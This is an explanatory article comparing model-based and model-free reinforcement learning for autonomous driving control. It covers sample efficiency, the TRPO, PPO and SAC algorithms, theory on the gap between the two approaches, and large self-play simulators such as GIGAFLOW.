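# Model-based and model-free reinforcement learning for controlling autonomous vehicles: data needs, learned environments and model error

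## Reinforcement learning for driving, with and without a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a number that scores the result, and the learning algorithm adjusts the controller to score higher in future. This appeals for autonomous vehicles partly because the usual way of building their controls is laborious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Car Path Planning and Control* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2024) divides a vehicle's software into perception, planning and control. Developers set the parameters of the planning and control layers by hand and tune them in simulation and on test sites, and adapting them to a new setting is slow.

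A learning algorithm replaces that tuning with driving experience, which it can use in two ways. Model-free learning adjusts the controller directly, according to what worked. Model-based learning also fits a model that predicts how the car and the traffic will respond, and uses the predictions to train the controller or to choose its actions. The controller can learn from predictions without using fuel or risking a crash, but the predictions can be wrong. Whether model-based learning is worth using in vehicles depends on how much driving the predictions save and how their errors affect the controller.

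### Keeping a distance from the car ahead

The simplest useful driving problem has one car following another in a single lane. The controlled car is the ego vehicle, and the one in front is the leader. In *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026) define the **state** at each moment as four numbers: the ego vehicle's speed, the leader's speed relative to it, the gap between the bumpers, and the time gap the ego vehicle is supposed to keep. The **action** is an acceleration between −4 m/s² (emergency braking on a dry road) and 2 m/s² (comfortable acceleration).

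The **transition function** gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. Part of it can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the leader 18 m/s, and the gap is 30 metres. If the ego vehicle brakes at 2 m/s², then a tenth of a second later its speed is 19.8 m/s and the gap is 29.8 metres. What the leader does in that tenth of a second can't be calculated this way, because it depends on a person. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) took the leader's speed from recordings of 1,341 car-following episodes in 45 minutes of traffic on a Californian freeway. A recorded leader does the same thing whatever the car behind it does. Most studies of a single controlled car count other road users as part of the environment, whether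 the leader is recorded, simulated or real. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes this convention. The transition function therefore includes other drivers' habits as well as the physics.

This set-up is a Markov decision process, which assumes that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next. That is only roughly true for driving, because the driver of the lead car may be about to turn off the road and the four numbers in the state don't include this. A common remedy is to add the last few observations to the state.

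The **reward** scores each step. Zhu and colleagues add up three terms. The safety term uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed (15 seconds in the example above). Above 7 seconds the term is zero. Below that it is the logarithm of the time to collision divided by 7, a penalty that grows without limit as a crash approaches. The efficiency term is highest when the ego vehicle passes a point about 1.3 seconds after the leader, which is roughly the most common interval in the recordings. The comfort term penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Kumar and colleagues add a flat penalty of 50 for any collision, and their efficiency term favours a gap equal to a minimum standing distance plus speed times the desired time gap. *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience* (2021) sets these to 2 metres and 1.5 seconds,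 which gives a gap of 32 metres at 20 m/s, so the car in the example is slightly too close. Designers choose the terms and their weights, so reward totals from two studies are rarely comparable.

A driver who looked only at the next tenth of a second would never ease off early. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the **return**, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones counting for less:

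Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead the controller effectively looks, on the order of 1/(1 − γ) steps. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to 2 seconds when each step lasts 0.1 seconds. Zhu and colleagues used 0.99 with steps of the same length, which by this rule corresponds to 10 seconds, or 200 metres of road at 20 m/s.

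The controller is the **policy**, a function from states to actions. In Zhu and colleagues' study it is a neural network with a single hidden layer of 30 units, or roughly 150 adjustable numbers. A **value function** gives the expected return from a state if a given policy controls the car from then on. The action-value function, or Q-function, gives the expected return if the car first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. Many algorithms learn a value function alongside the policy because it indicates whether an action was good before all its consequences are known.

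A **sample** is one step of experience, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. **Sample efficiency** is how well a policy performs for a given number of samples from the target environment, where the policy is meant to work. It does not take computing time into account.

### Which samples an update may use

Algorithms differ in which samples they can learn from. OpenAI's *Part 2: Kinds of RL Algorithms*, a teaching text from 2018, defines an **on-policy** method as one that updates the policy only with data collected by the most recent version of the policy. An **off-policy** method can use data from any point in training. Murphy defines off-policy more broadly, allowing actions from any source, including human demonstrations. Among the algorithms that driving studies use most, TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) are on-policy,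 while SAC (soft actor-critic) and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) are off-policy.

Zhu and colleagues trained their car-following policy with DDPG. Their program kept the latest 7,000 samples, just under 12 minutes of driving, in a replay buffer and drew 32 of them at random for each update. The same moment of braking could therefore be used in many updates, whereas an on-policy method would have discarded it once the policy changed.

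Learning a model is naturally off-policy. How far the gap closes when a car brakes at 2 m/s² does not depend on whether a human driver, an old policy or the newest policy chose to brake, so data from all three are equally valid samples of the transition function. Data from an old policy may still be less useful if that policy never visited the states the new one reaches.

### What makes a method model-free

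Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) give the standard definitions in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*. A model-free method learns a controller without learning a model, while a model-based method learns a model and derives a controller from it. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction. The model predicts the next state and usually the reward, approximating the transition and reward functions of the target environment.

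Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use a different definition. They count a method as model-based if it uses a model, known or learned, and also learns a policy or value function that covers all states. This includes AlphaZero, a game-playing program that plans with the known rules of the game, but excludes systems that plan with a learned model without learning a policy or value function. For driving, the narrower requirement that the model be learned is more useful, because no one knows exactly how traffic will behave, whereas AlphaZero is given the rules of chess. Planning with a learned model also counts as model-based here, even without a learned policy or value function, because it raises the same questions about data and error.

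Replay buffers make the distinction between model-based and model-free learning less clear. Moerland and colleagues point out that a replay buffer is close to being a model, since it is a table of which state followed which action. But a buffer can only return steps that happened, while a learned model can also predict the result of braking at 3 m/s² when the car has only ever braked at 2. That prediction may be right or wrong.

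Simulators are the most common source of confusion about the term "model-free". A policy trained with PPO in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with rendered streets, is model-free, even though a simulator is a model of traffic in the everyday sense. The label depends on whether the learning algorithm learns to predict the simulator or uses the simulator's equations to plan. PPO does neither, and only sends CARLA an action and gets back a state and a reward, as it would on a real road.

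In *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation*, Korbmacher, Straub and colleagues (2025) simulated a 220-metre ring road with 15 to 25 cars. They trained a PPO policy for each car to keep its distance, with random emergency stops added. Each policy had 200,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, or about five and a half hours of simulated driving. Each step was a sample from the target environment, the simulated ring road. The simulator made the samples easier to collect but did not reduce the number that PPO used.

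### Three meanings of "model"

Driving papers use the word "model" for at least three things. The first is a **hand-written simulator**, such as CARLA or the traffic simulator SUMO, which supplies training samples. According to Rahmani and colleagues, the popular simulators move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded trajectories, so their traffic is less varied and less responsive than real traffic. If the policy is meant for the road, these shortcomings matter in much the same way as a learned model's errors, even though the training method is still model-free.

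The model in "model-based" reinforcement learning is a **learned environment model**. This is a predictor, usually a neural network, that an algorithm fits to samples. It takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often a reward.

An **engineer's equations of motion** are formulas for how a vehicle moves, such as the update of speed and gap in the braking example. They are compact and easy to inspect, but they omit some real effects. In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, Hart and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that their equations apply the commanded acceleration immediately, whereas a real drivetrain responds with a non-negligible delay, especially when speeding up. Engineers have similar formulas for drivers. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model, which computes a follower's acceleration from quantities such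 as its speed and its gap to the car ahead.

The three overlap in practice. A simulator contains equations of motion, and when their coefficients come from data, those equations are already a simple learned model. Moerland and colleagues note that control engineers have long practised model learning under the name of system identification. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) combines two kinds of model. The Intelligent Driver Model first forecasts the leading vehicles' paths, and a neural network trained on data then refines the forecast. Confusingly, traffic researchers also use "car-following model" for the follower's own behaviour, so the "model" in the papers by Zhu and colleagues and by Hart and colleagues is the policy.

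### Three driving tasks

What a learned model would have to predict depends on the task, and studies of reinforcement learning for vehicles mix at least three.

In **trajectory following**, the controller must keep to a path that another part of the software has already chosen. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, trained a policy to do this while avoiding obstacles. In experiments that included tests with a real vehicle in the loop, the policy tracked the path more accurately than a conventional controller. Yang and colleagues attribute the weakness of conventional methods to the simplified vehicle and interaction models those methods use to run in real time. Apart from the obstacles, a model for this task only has to capture the car's response to steering, throttle and brakes, which is fairly repeatable.

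Speed regulation in traffic is the car-following problem. The car's own motion is easier to predict than the behaviour of other drivers. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, the time to collision fell below 5 seconds in 8 per cent of cases under the learned policy, against 35 per cent for the human drivers in the recordings. The simulated ego vehicle obeyed the equations of motion perfectly and the lead vehicle replayed recorded driving, so the result is evidence about the policy in that simulation but only weak evidence about how it would perform on a road.

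When **driving from camera images**, a policy has to extract speeds and gaps from pixels instead of receiving them as numbers, and a model has to predict either future images or a compressed code for them. *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a modest experiment of this kind. On a simplified track without parking spaces or pedestrian crossings, a policy with earlier training completed five test episodes of 2,048 steps each without crashing.

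Needing fewer samples on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method will need fewer on the others. For example, a few minutes of data might be enough to learn how a car responds to braking but include no case of another driver stopping suddenly.

### The argument for model-based learning

The case for using a learned model in vehicle control rests on four premises:

1. Model-free reinforcement learning needs many samples.
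2. Samples of real driving are costly or dangerous to collect.
3. A learned model can replace many of those samples.
4. The model's errors can be kept harmless.

The evidence on each follows, roughly in that order. The premises are not equally secure, and they are not independent of one another.

Martin (2026), in the university lecture *Sample efficiency I*, says that model-free learning usually needs on the order of millions of steps. At ten steps a second, a million steps take about 28 hours, which a test driver could cover in a week. The driving itself is a bigger obstacle than the time, because an untrained policy brakes and accelerates more or less at random and still has to learn how bad a collision is. Martin also notes that millions of steps are usually no problem when a simulator is available. Someone satisfied with a hand-written simulator can therefore accept that model-free learning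 needs a lot of data and still see no need for a learned model.

The fewer real samples a model is trained on, the more data collection it saves, but the less accurate its predictions are likely to be. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) treats training an accurate model from few samples as the central problem of the field. The model's errors also do more harm than random noise would, because the policy is trained to find whatever earns reward. OpenAI describes the biggest challenge of learning a model as the policy's ability to exploit the model's errors, so that it does well in the model and badly in the real environment. For example, if a traffic model is trained on recordings that contain no emergency stops, following half a second behind another vehicle is safe in the model, and a policy trained there with a reward that favours short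 gaps will learn to do it.

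## Why TRPO, PPO and SAC need so many driving samples

A model-free algorithm can learn an action's effects only by having the policy take it, so TRPO, PPO and SAC train policies that act partly at random. In car-following, the neural network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the program draws the acceleration from that curve. Training shifts the curve towards accelerations that led to higher returns. The number of samples needed depends largely on how the algorithm evaluates an acceleration and how long it can keep using each sample.

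SAC and PPO are common choices for path planning in the 45 recent papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed. TRPO is older than both, and PPO began as a simplification of it.

### TRPO: one cautious step per batch

TRPO judges an action by its **advantage**, which is the action-value minus the value of the state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the policy can expect a return of −5 from some state, and braking gently there gives an expected return of −4, then braking gently has an advantage of 1. Making such actions more likely improves the policy, but an update that goes too far can ruin it. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) limit how far each update can go:

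maximise the average of ρ · A over the batch, subject to average KL(old policy, new policy) ≤ δ

Here ρ is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Schulman and colleagues set δ to 0.01. If the policy draws acceleration from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of 1 m/s², the mean can move by about 0.14 m/s² per update. Changing from coasting to braking at 2 m/s² in every state would then take about 14 updates.

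An update has three steps:

1. The program runs the current policy and records each state and action, with the discounted sum of the rewards that followed.
2. It averages over these records to estimate the objective and the constraint.
3. It calculates a direction of improvement and shortens the step until the objective rises and the constraint holds.

The algorithm then discards the batch and collects another. The ratio ρ corrects for how the new policy chooses actions differently, but the batch still contains only states that the old policy reached. If the new policy follows the car ahead more closely, it will reach 15-metre gaps that the batch may not contain.

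Schulman and colleagues prove a bound on the harm this mismatch can cause. The new policy's true return is at least the estimated return minus C times the largest divergence between the old and new policies in any state, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)² and ε is the largest advantage. With a discount factor of 0.99, C is almost 40,000 times ε. This penalty would allow only very small policy updates, so the practical algorithm limits the average divergence instead, which is a looser constraint, and gives up the guarantee.

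In their TRPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues list a million steps per update and 200 updates for each of two simulated robots, one hopping and one walking. That makes 200 million steps per robot. At ten steps a second, a car would have to drive nonstop for 231 days to collect that many. They suggested that combining TRPO with a learned model could substantially reduce the data it needs and make it usable where samples are hard to collect.

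### PPO: several passes, then a new batch

PPO gets more out of each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, drop the constraint and change the objective instead:

maximise the average of min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is here a setting, usually 0.2. Suppose braking at 2 m/s² had an advantage of 1, and the update has made it 1.5 times as likely. The objective counts the ratio as only 1.2, so making the action even more likely doesn't increase the objective. If the advantage was −1 instead, the minimum keeps the full −1.5, and the next gradient step lowers the action's probability.

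PPO estimates advantages with the help of a learned value function. At each step it calculates how much better things went than the value function predicted:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The advantage is a weighted sum of these surprises, in which later ones count for less.

In their robot experiments with PPO, Schulman and colleagues collected 2,048 steps at a time, equivalent to about three and a half minutes of driving at ten steps a second. They went through each batch ten times in groups of 64, for a total of 320 gradient steps, and then discarded it. The clipping makes ten passes possible. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 over seven tasks with clipping and −0.39 without it. The second average is negative because training on one task ended far below the random policy. Samples from an old policy therefore remain useful for only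 a short time, and only if the new policy stays close to the old one.

### SAC: old samples, uncertain targets

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced SAC in *Soft Actor-Critic* partly because the data needs of model-free methods limited their use outside simulation. The version described here is the one in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). It maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

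maximise the expected sum of rₜ + α · H(policy at sₜ)

H is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the bell curve is wider. The temperature α sets how much the bonus counts, and the algorithm adjusts α during training to keep the average entropy near a target. The bonus stops the policy from settling on one way of driving too early.

SAC judges actions with a **critic**, a neural network that estimates the action-value function. For a stored sample of state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, training moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards this target:

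y = r + γ · [ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

Here π is the current policy, a′ is an action newly sampled from it, and Q₁ and Q₂ are slowly updated copies of two critics. The formula does not depend on the policy that chose a, so old samples remain valid. SAC keeps the latest million samples in its replay buffer. After each new step, it draws 256 of them at random, updates the critics, and then moves the policy towards actions to which the critics assign high values.

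The **update-to-data ratio** is the number of updates per new sample. The table compares the three algorithms at the settings their inventors used on simulated robots.

| Algorithm | New samples per batch | Updates per batch | Update-to-data ratio | Average uses of each sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (hopping robot) | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| PPO | 2,048 | 320 | 0.16 | 10 |
| SAC | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 256 |

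SAC could in principle make 20 or 100 updates per sample, but its target y consists mostly of the critic's own estimate of future rewards. That estimate is close to random at the start of training and still contains errors later. Because the policy moves towards the actions with the highest estimates, it tends to favour actions whose value is overestimated, and those overestimates then enter the next targets. Using the lower of two critics' estimates reduces the problem but does not remove it. More updates on the same data can therefore fit the policy more closely to the critic's errors, much as a policy trained in a learned model can exploit the model's errors.

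Even so, SAC needs far less data than the TRPO figures suggest. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot to walk without simulation in 160,000 steps, or about two hours. They also trained a robot hand to turn a valve in three hours, compared with the 7.4 hours they cite for PPO on the same task. When the hand had to find the valve's position from camera images, training took 20 hours, although this version also started from more varied positions. Model-free learning on real hardware is therefore possible when the task is narrow and failures do little harm. A person could put the walking robot back on its feet after a fall, though Haarnoja and colleagues warn that too many falls would damage it.

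### What uses up the samples

Four separate difficulties lie behind these numbers.

One reason is the variance of the gradient estimate. The return after a single braking action also depends on everything the leader and the ego vehicle do over the next ten seconds or so. To isolate the effect of the braking, the algorithm has to average over many similar situations, and halving the random error takes four times as many samples. The TRPO paper describes the vine method, which returns the simulator to the same state several times and tries a different action each time, while keeping the other random events the same. This makes the comparison much less noisy but needs far more simulated steps. The method is impossible on a real road, because nobody can return the traffic to an earlier state. A learned model can restart from any state, which is one reason it might save real samples.

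The consequences of an action can also arrive late. Suppose the ego vehicle fails to ease off and hits the leader five seconds later. With steps of 0.1 seconds, 50 actions separate the mistake from the collision. Discounted at 0.99 per step, a collision penalty of 50 is worth about 30 at the moment of the mistake, and the actions in between are penalised more heavily, including any hard braking that came too late. TRPO can distinguish the mistake from these later actions only by averaging over many trajectories. SAC passes the penalty back through the critic, from each state to the one before it, and the slow copies delay this further. At their usual setting, they trail the critics by roughly 200 updates, or 20 seconds of driving at one update per sample.

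Exploration is undirected too. The program usually draws a new random acceleration at every step, and over several seconds the draws largely cancel out. If they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the change in speed after five seconds has a standard deviation of only 0.7 m/s. Braking steadily at 1 m/s² would change the speed by 5 m/s, which is seven standard deviations. Random draws will almost never produce this, so the policy has to reach it through a series of small improvements. SAC's entropy bonus keeps the spread of the draws wide, but it does not direct the policy towards situations on which it has little data.

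Finally, the reward carries little information. In the car-following task, each step gives the algorithm one reward and a next state of four numbers. A model learns to predict all four, while a model-free critic uses them only to calculate a single target value. A crash is especially uninformative. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of planning with learned driving models, points out that a failure teaches the learner only the outcome, not what it should have done instead.

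The extra information in the next state is not always useful. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) note in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that a model has more to learn and may waste effort on parts of the environment that don't matter for control. In a camera image, those parts could include most of the buildings and the sky.

### What theory proves about the gap

Intuitive arguments therefore support both sides, but two theoretical results show when model-based methods do better. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) studies a standard control engineering problem in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, plus random noise. The cost is quadratic, so doubling a deviation quadruples the cost. Keeping a car in the middle of its lane at constant speed is roughly this kind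 of problem.

They first ask how much data is needed to estimate the value function of a fixed controller. The model-based method fits the linear dynamics to the recorded states and calculates the value function from the fitted dynamics. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, fits the value function directly to the observed costs. If the state consists of n numbers and the recording has T steps, the squared error of the model-based method in one family of cases is at most proportional to n²/T. The squared error of the model-free method is at least proportional to n³/T, so it needs on the order of n times as much data for the same accuracy. No method can improve on the model-based rate in this family by more than a constant factor.

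Counting equations helps explain the result. When the state has four numbers, the dynamics have 16 unknown coefficients, and each step gives four equations, one for each number in the next state. The value function has only ten unknown coefficients, but each step gives just one equation.

Tu and Recht find that the gap between model-based and model-free methods is several factors of the state and action dimensions when a controller is learned from scratch. They prove this for a special case in which control effort carries no penalty and the best controller can cancel any deviation at once. Their model-free method is a plain policy gradient, which is related to TRPO and PPO but simpler. All of these comparisons hold in the limit of large amounts of data.

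Sun and colleagues prove a much larger gap under different assumptions. They construct a family of environments with tasks of H steps, in which a model-based algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy after a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with H. Any model-free algorithm needs on the order of 2ᴴ attempts, and 2ᴴ is about a billion when H is 30. With fewer attempts, the model-free algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance of ending up with a policy far from optimal in at least one of these environments.

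This result depends heavily on how Sun and colleagues define the two kinds of algorithm. Their model-free algorithm receives only the outputs of a given set of candidate value functions or policies, not the state itself. In these environments, those outputs leave out information that the model-based algorithm can use. If the set of candidates is rich enough, the outputs reveal the state and the proof no longer applies. PPO and SAC use large neural networks that take the state as input, so the exponential gap probably doesn't apply to them. Sun and colleagues also cite work showing almost no gap in problems small enough to list every state in a table.

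Both results also assume that the model can be exactly right. Tu and Recht fit linear dynamics to a linear system, and Sun and colleagues require the true environment to be among the candidate models. A car's response to its brakes might come close to meeting this assumption, but no one has a set of candidate models known to contain the true behaviour of human drivers. When every candidate is wrong, more data does not remove the error. Tu and Recht mention a common rule of thumb that model-free methods need more samples but perform better in the end because they have no model error. Neither theorem establishes whether this is true for driving.

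### How long it takes to see a rare crash

The difficulty is greatest for the events that matter most, such as crashes. Suppose policy A crashes once per 100,000 steps and policy B once per 200,000. How many steps of each would it take to tell that B is safer by counting crashes?

After N steps with each policy, the expected numbers of crashes are N/100,000 and N/200,000, and the expected difference is N/200,000. The variance of a count of rare, independent events is equal to its mean, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of the two expected counts added together. Requiring the difference to be two standard errors gives:

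N/200,000 = 2 · √(N/100,000 + N/200,000)

If m is the number of crashes expected from B, N/200,000, this becomes m = 2√(3m), so m = 12 and N = 2.4 million. Policy A would crash about 24 times and policy B about 12, a difference of 12 with a standard error of √36, or 6.

At ten steps a second, 2.4 million steps take 67 hours for each policy. Even then, the observed difference would be less than two standard errors about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about twice as much driving. Policy A also drives very badly, crashing every 2.8 hours. If both policies crashed a thousand times less often, the comparison would take 67,000 hours of driving for each policy.

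A learning algorithm has to make many such comparisons, because every update is a guess about which of many small changes would improve the policy. A PPO batch of 2,048 steps collected with policy A has about a 2 per cent chance of containing a crash, so about 98 per cent of batches contain no direct evidence about crashes.

Denser rewards greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the reward also penalises close approaches, as the time-to-collision term in Zhu and colleagues' car-following study does. Policy A spends 1 per cent of its steps in close approaches, policy B spends 0.5 per cent, and each approach lasts three seconds. The same calculation, with approaches in place of crashes, gives 72,000 steps for each policy, or two hours of driving instead of 67.

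However, the two hours of data measure close approaches, not crashes. If B has fewer close approaches because it keeps a longer gap, it will probably crash less too. But if it still reacts too late when another car cuts in, the denser reward may rank it above a safer policy. The designer needs less data with this reward, but has to assume which near misses predict crashes.

### What model-free driving agents have used

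The number of samples in driving studies varies with the task and with what the policy observes. In *Guided Policy Search Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Chen and Tomizuka (2020) trained SAC in CARLA on straight roads, 90-degree turns and a roundabout. Without other vehicles, the policy observed only the car's sideways deviation, heading error and speed. SAC took more than 100,000 steps, or nearly three hours of simulated driving, while a model-based method reached similar performance after about 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. Xu and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency, but the model-based method started from a simple working controller, whereas SAC started from random weights and had to learn to stay on the road. The model-based method also trained a linear policy, which has far fewer parameters than SAC's neural network.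 It is therefore unclear how much of the hundredfold difference was due to the model.

Driving through a whole town takes more samples. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that turns a bird's-eye image of the surroundings into low-level driving commands. Qu and colleagues, who use the same agent as their expert, identify it as a PPO agent and say that such agents take millions of simulator steps to train. The agent set a new upper bound on performance in CARLA. Zhang and colleagues also used it to teach a camera-only policy, which succeeded in 78 per cent of test drives through dense traffic in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather.

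The 2020 and 2021 figures are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of scale, because training runs in faster simulators have reached billions of samples.

### How much of this is the algorithms' fault

There is good evidence that model-free learning can need fewer samples than TRPO, PPO and SAC do as people usually run them. Without learning a model, PPO takes hundreds of gradient steps on a batch where TRPO takes one, and SAC reuses samples that PPO would discard. Making more updates per sample can reduce the data needed further if the critic's errors are controlled. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Trajectory Control* (Frauenknecht, Ehlgen and Trimpe, 2023) reports a CARLA test in which SAC needed about 500,000 steps to come close to its final performance, whereas REDQ, a model-free method with ten critics and 20 updates per sample, needed about 50,000.

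Model-free learning needs many samples with the standard algorithms at their usual settings, but not necessarily otherwise. A study that compares a learned model only with ordinary SAC or PPO will probably overstate the model's contribution, because part of the reduction in samples may come from making more updates.

Better algorithms mainly reduce the number of samples needed to overcome noisy gradients and slow credit assignment. They help less when events are missing from the data. Fifty thousand steps with policy A would contain an average of 0.5 crashes, and further updates on the same data cannot add more. A learned model has an advantage here because it can predict that a shrinking gap will reach zero even if its data contain no collisions, provided they include the sudden braking that leads to one.

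## When simulated samples are cheap

Needing many samples is a problem only if they are expensive, as samples of real driving are. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with PPO on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic. They cite a rate of about one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. A policy that covered 1.6 billion km on real roads would have about 1,900 such crashes, even if it drove as safely as a human from the first day. In simulation, the run took under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs and cost less than $8,000, at the researchers' price of less than $5 per million km.

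### Three costs

Training a driving policy can involve real driving, simulation and neural network computation. Real driving requires vehicles and staff and carries risk. Each simulator step takes time because a program must compute what happens next. Computation is also needed to run the policy's neural network when it chooses actions, and to update it afterwards.

A learned environment model reduces the amount of real driving needed, and it can replace steps in a slow simulator. But a neural network has to compute each predicted step, so if the target environment is a fast simulator, a predicted step may take more computation than the simulated step it replaces.

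CARLA is a slow simulator. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, report that starting a new episode in the current version of CARLA's main benchmark can take up to a minute. Even after they removed much of this delay, collecting and training on 10 million samples took 32 hours on one GPU, or about 87 samples a second. GIGAFLOW, a simulator by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, processes about 1.2 million samples a second on eight GPUs, including training.

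### How a fast simulator works

GIGAFLOW is fast mostly because it leaves out detail. It renders no images and represents each vehicle as a rectangle with a position, heading and speed. The policy receives a list of numbers describing its own vehicle, up to 20 nearby road users and the closest parts of the road. Every 0.3 seconds of simulated time, it picks one of 12 actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration. Simple equations of motion then give the vehicle's next position. The program detects collisions but does not simulate what happens to the vehicles afterwards.

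The map is a set of four-sided tiles, each about a metre long. Before training, the program calculates what a driver would observe of the road from each tile, so during training it only has to look this up. It also divides the map into large squares and checks for collisions only between vehicles in the same square, rather than between every pair of vehicles in a world.

The rest of the speed comes from running 38,400 worlds in parallel, with up to 150 vehicles in each. One pass through the neural network chooses actions for about 2.6 million vehicles. The pass is quick because the network has only six million parameters.

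### Self-play

A fast simulator still needs something to control the other cars. In **self-play**, the policy being trained drives every car. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that training a single policy for all vehicles saves computing time and memory. Each vehicle also supplies its own samples. According to *TerraZero* (2026), the traffic gets more competent as the policy improves, so the training becomes harder without anyone designing harder scenarios.

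Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give each vehicle its own random reward weights, size and response to the controls, so that the policy meets more than one kind of driver among its copies. One driver may give little weight to red lights, while another avoids any risk of collision. The policy observes the settings of the vehicle it is driving but not those of the others, so it has to be ready for careless drivers.

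Simulating careless drivers helps with the scarcity of crashes in ordinary driving data, because such drivers produce many more dangerous moments. The training program then concentrates on the informative samples by discarding up to 80 per cent of all samples, those whose estimated advantage is close to zero, such as steps of uneventful driving along a straight road.

Even so, some skills appeared late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million samples, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, they sometimes managed to merge from the far lane, and after 100 billion, they all got through reliably. It took a trillion samples to handle a harder test, in which road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights.

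### What the GIGAFLOW policy achieved

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on CARLA and on two benchmarks built from recorded traffic, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the best earlier result on all three without training on any of them. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. The researchers examined each collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. They attributed the others to erratic simulated traffic or to scenes that began with the policy's vehicle already colliding, typically with a pedestrian. These are the developers' own judgements, but they show how much simulator errors can distort a test.

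In the best-known result, the policy drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. For this test the researchers reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, let the policy act more often and set every driver's reward weights to favour safety. The figure comes from careful copies of one policy driving among each other, so it can't be compared directly with the 829,000 km for human drivers, who share the road with careless people and drive in bad weather.

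Much smaller training runs can also produce high success rates. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for one day on one GPU, using street layouts and starting positions from recorded traffic. In 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.8 per cent of vehicles reached their destinations and 0.44 per cent collided. But each scene lasts only nine seconds, so at that rate a vehicle would collide about once every 34 minutes of driving.

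### What counts as a sample

Jaeger and colleagues also used PPO. Their best policy scored 93.1 on a nuPlan benchmark after 1 billion samples, while GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 after 1 trillion. They estimate that the two needed similar amounts of computing overall, because GIGAFLOW produces samples much faster.

The thousandfold difference arises partly because GIGAFLOW counts one sample per vehicle per time step, whereas Jaeger and colleagues train a single vehicle in each scene. They point out that samples from many vehicles at the same moment may be less useful than the same number of separate time steps, since they could be seen as variations on one sample. GIGAFLOW has 2.6 million vehicles in 38,400 worlds, or about 68 per world. Counting one sample per world per time step reduces its trillion samples to about 15 billion, and the difference from a factor of 1,000 to about 15. The fair figure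 is probably somewhere in between, because cars in the same queue have almost the same experience but cars at opposite ends of a town do not.

The two policies were also trained for different purposes. Jaeger and colleagues trained theirs on recorded nuPlan scenes, with the same kinds of simulated traffic as in the test, and for the 93.1 result they adapted the reward to the benchmark's scoring formula. With their standard reward and half as many samples, the policy scored 90.6. GIGAFLOW's policy had never driven in nuPlan before the test and had to learn a range of driving styles. The comparison is good evidence that a high nuPlan score doesn't require a trillion samples, but weaker evidence about how many a more general policy needs.

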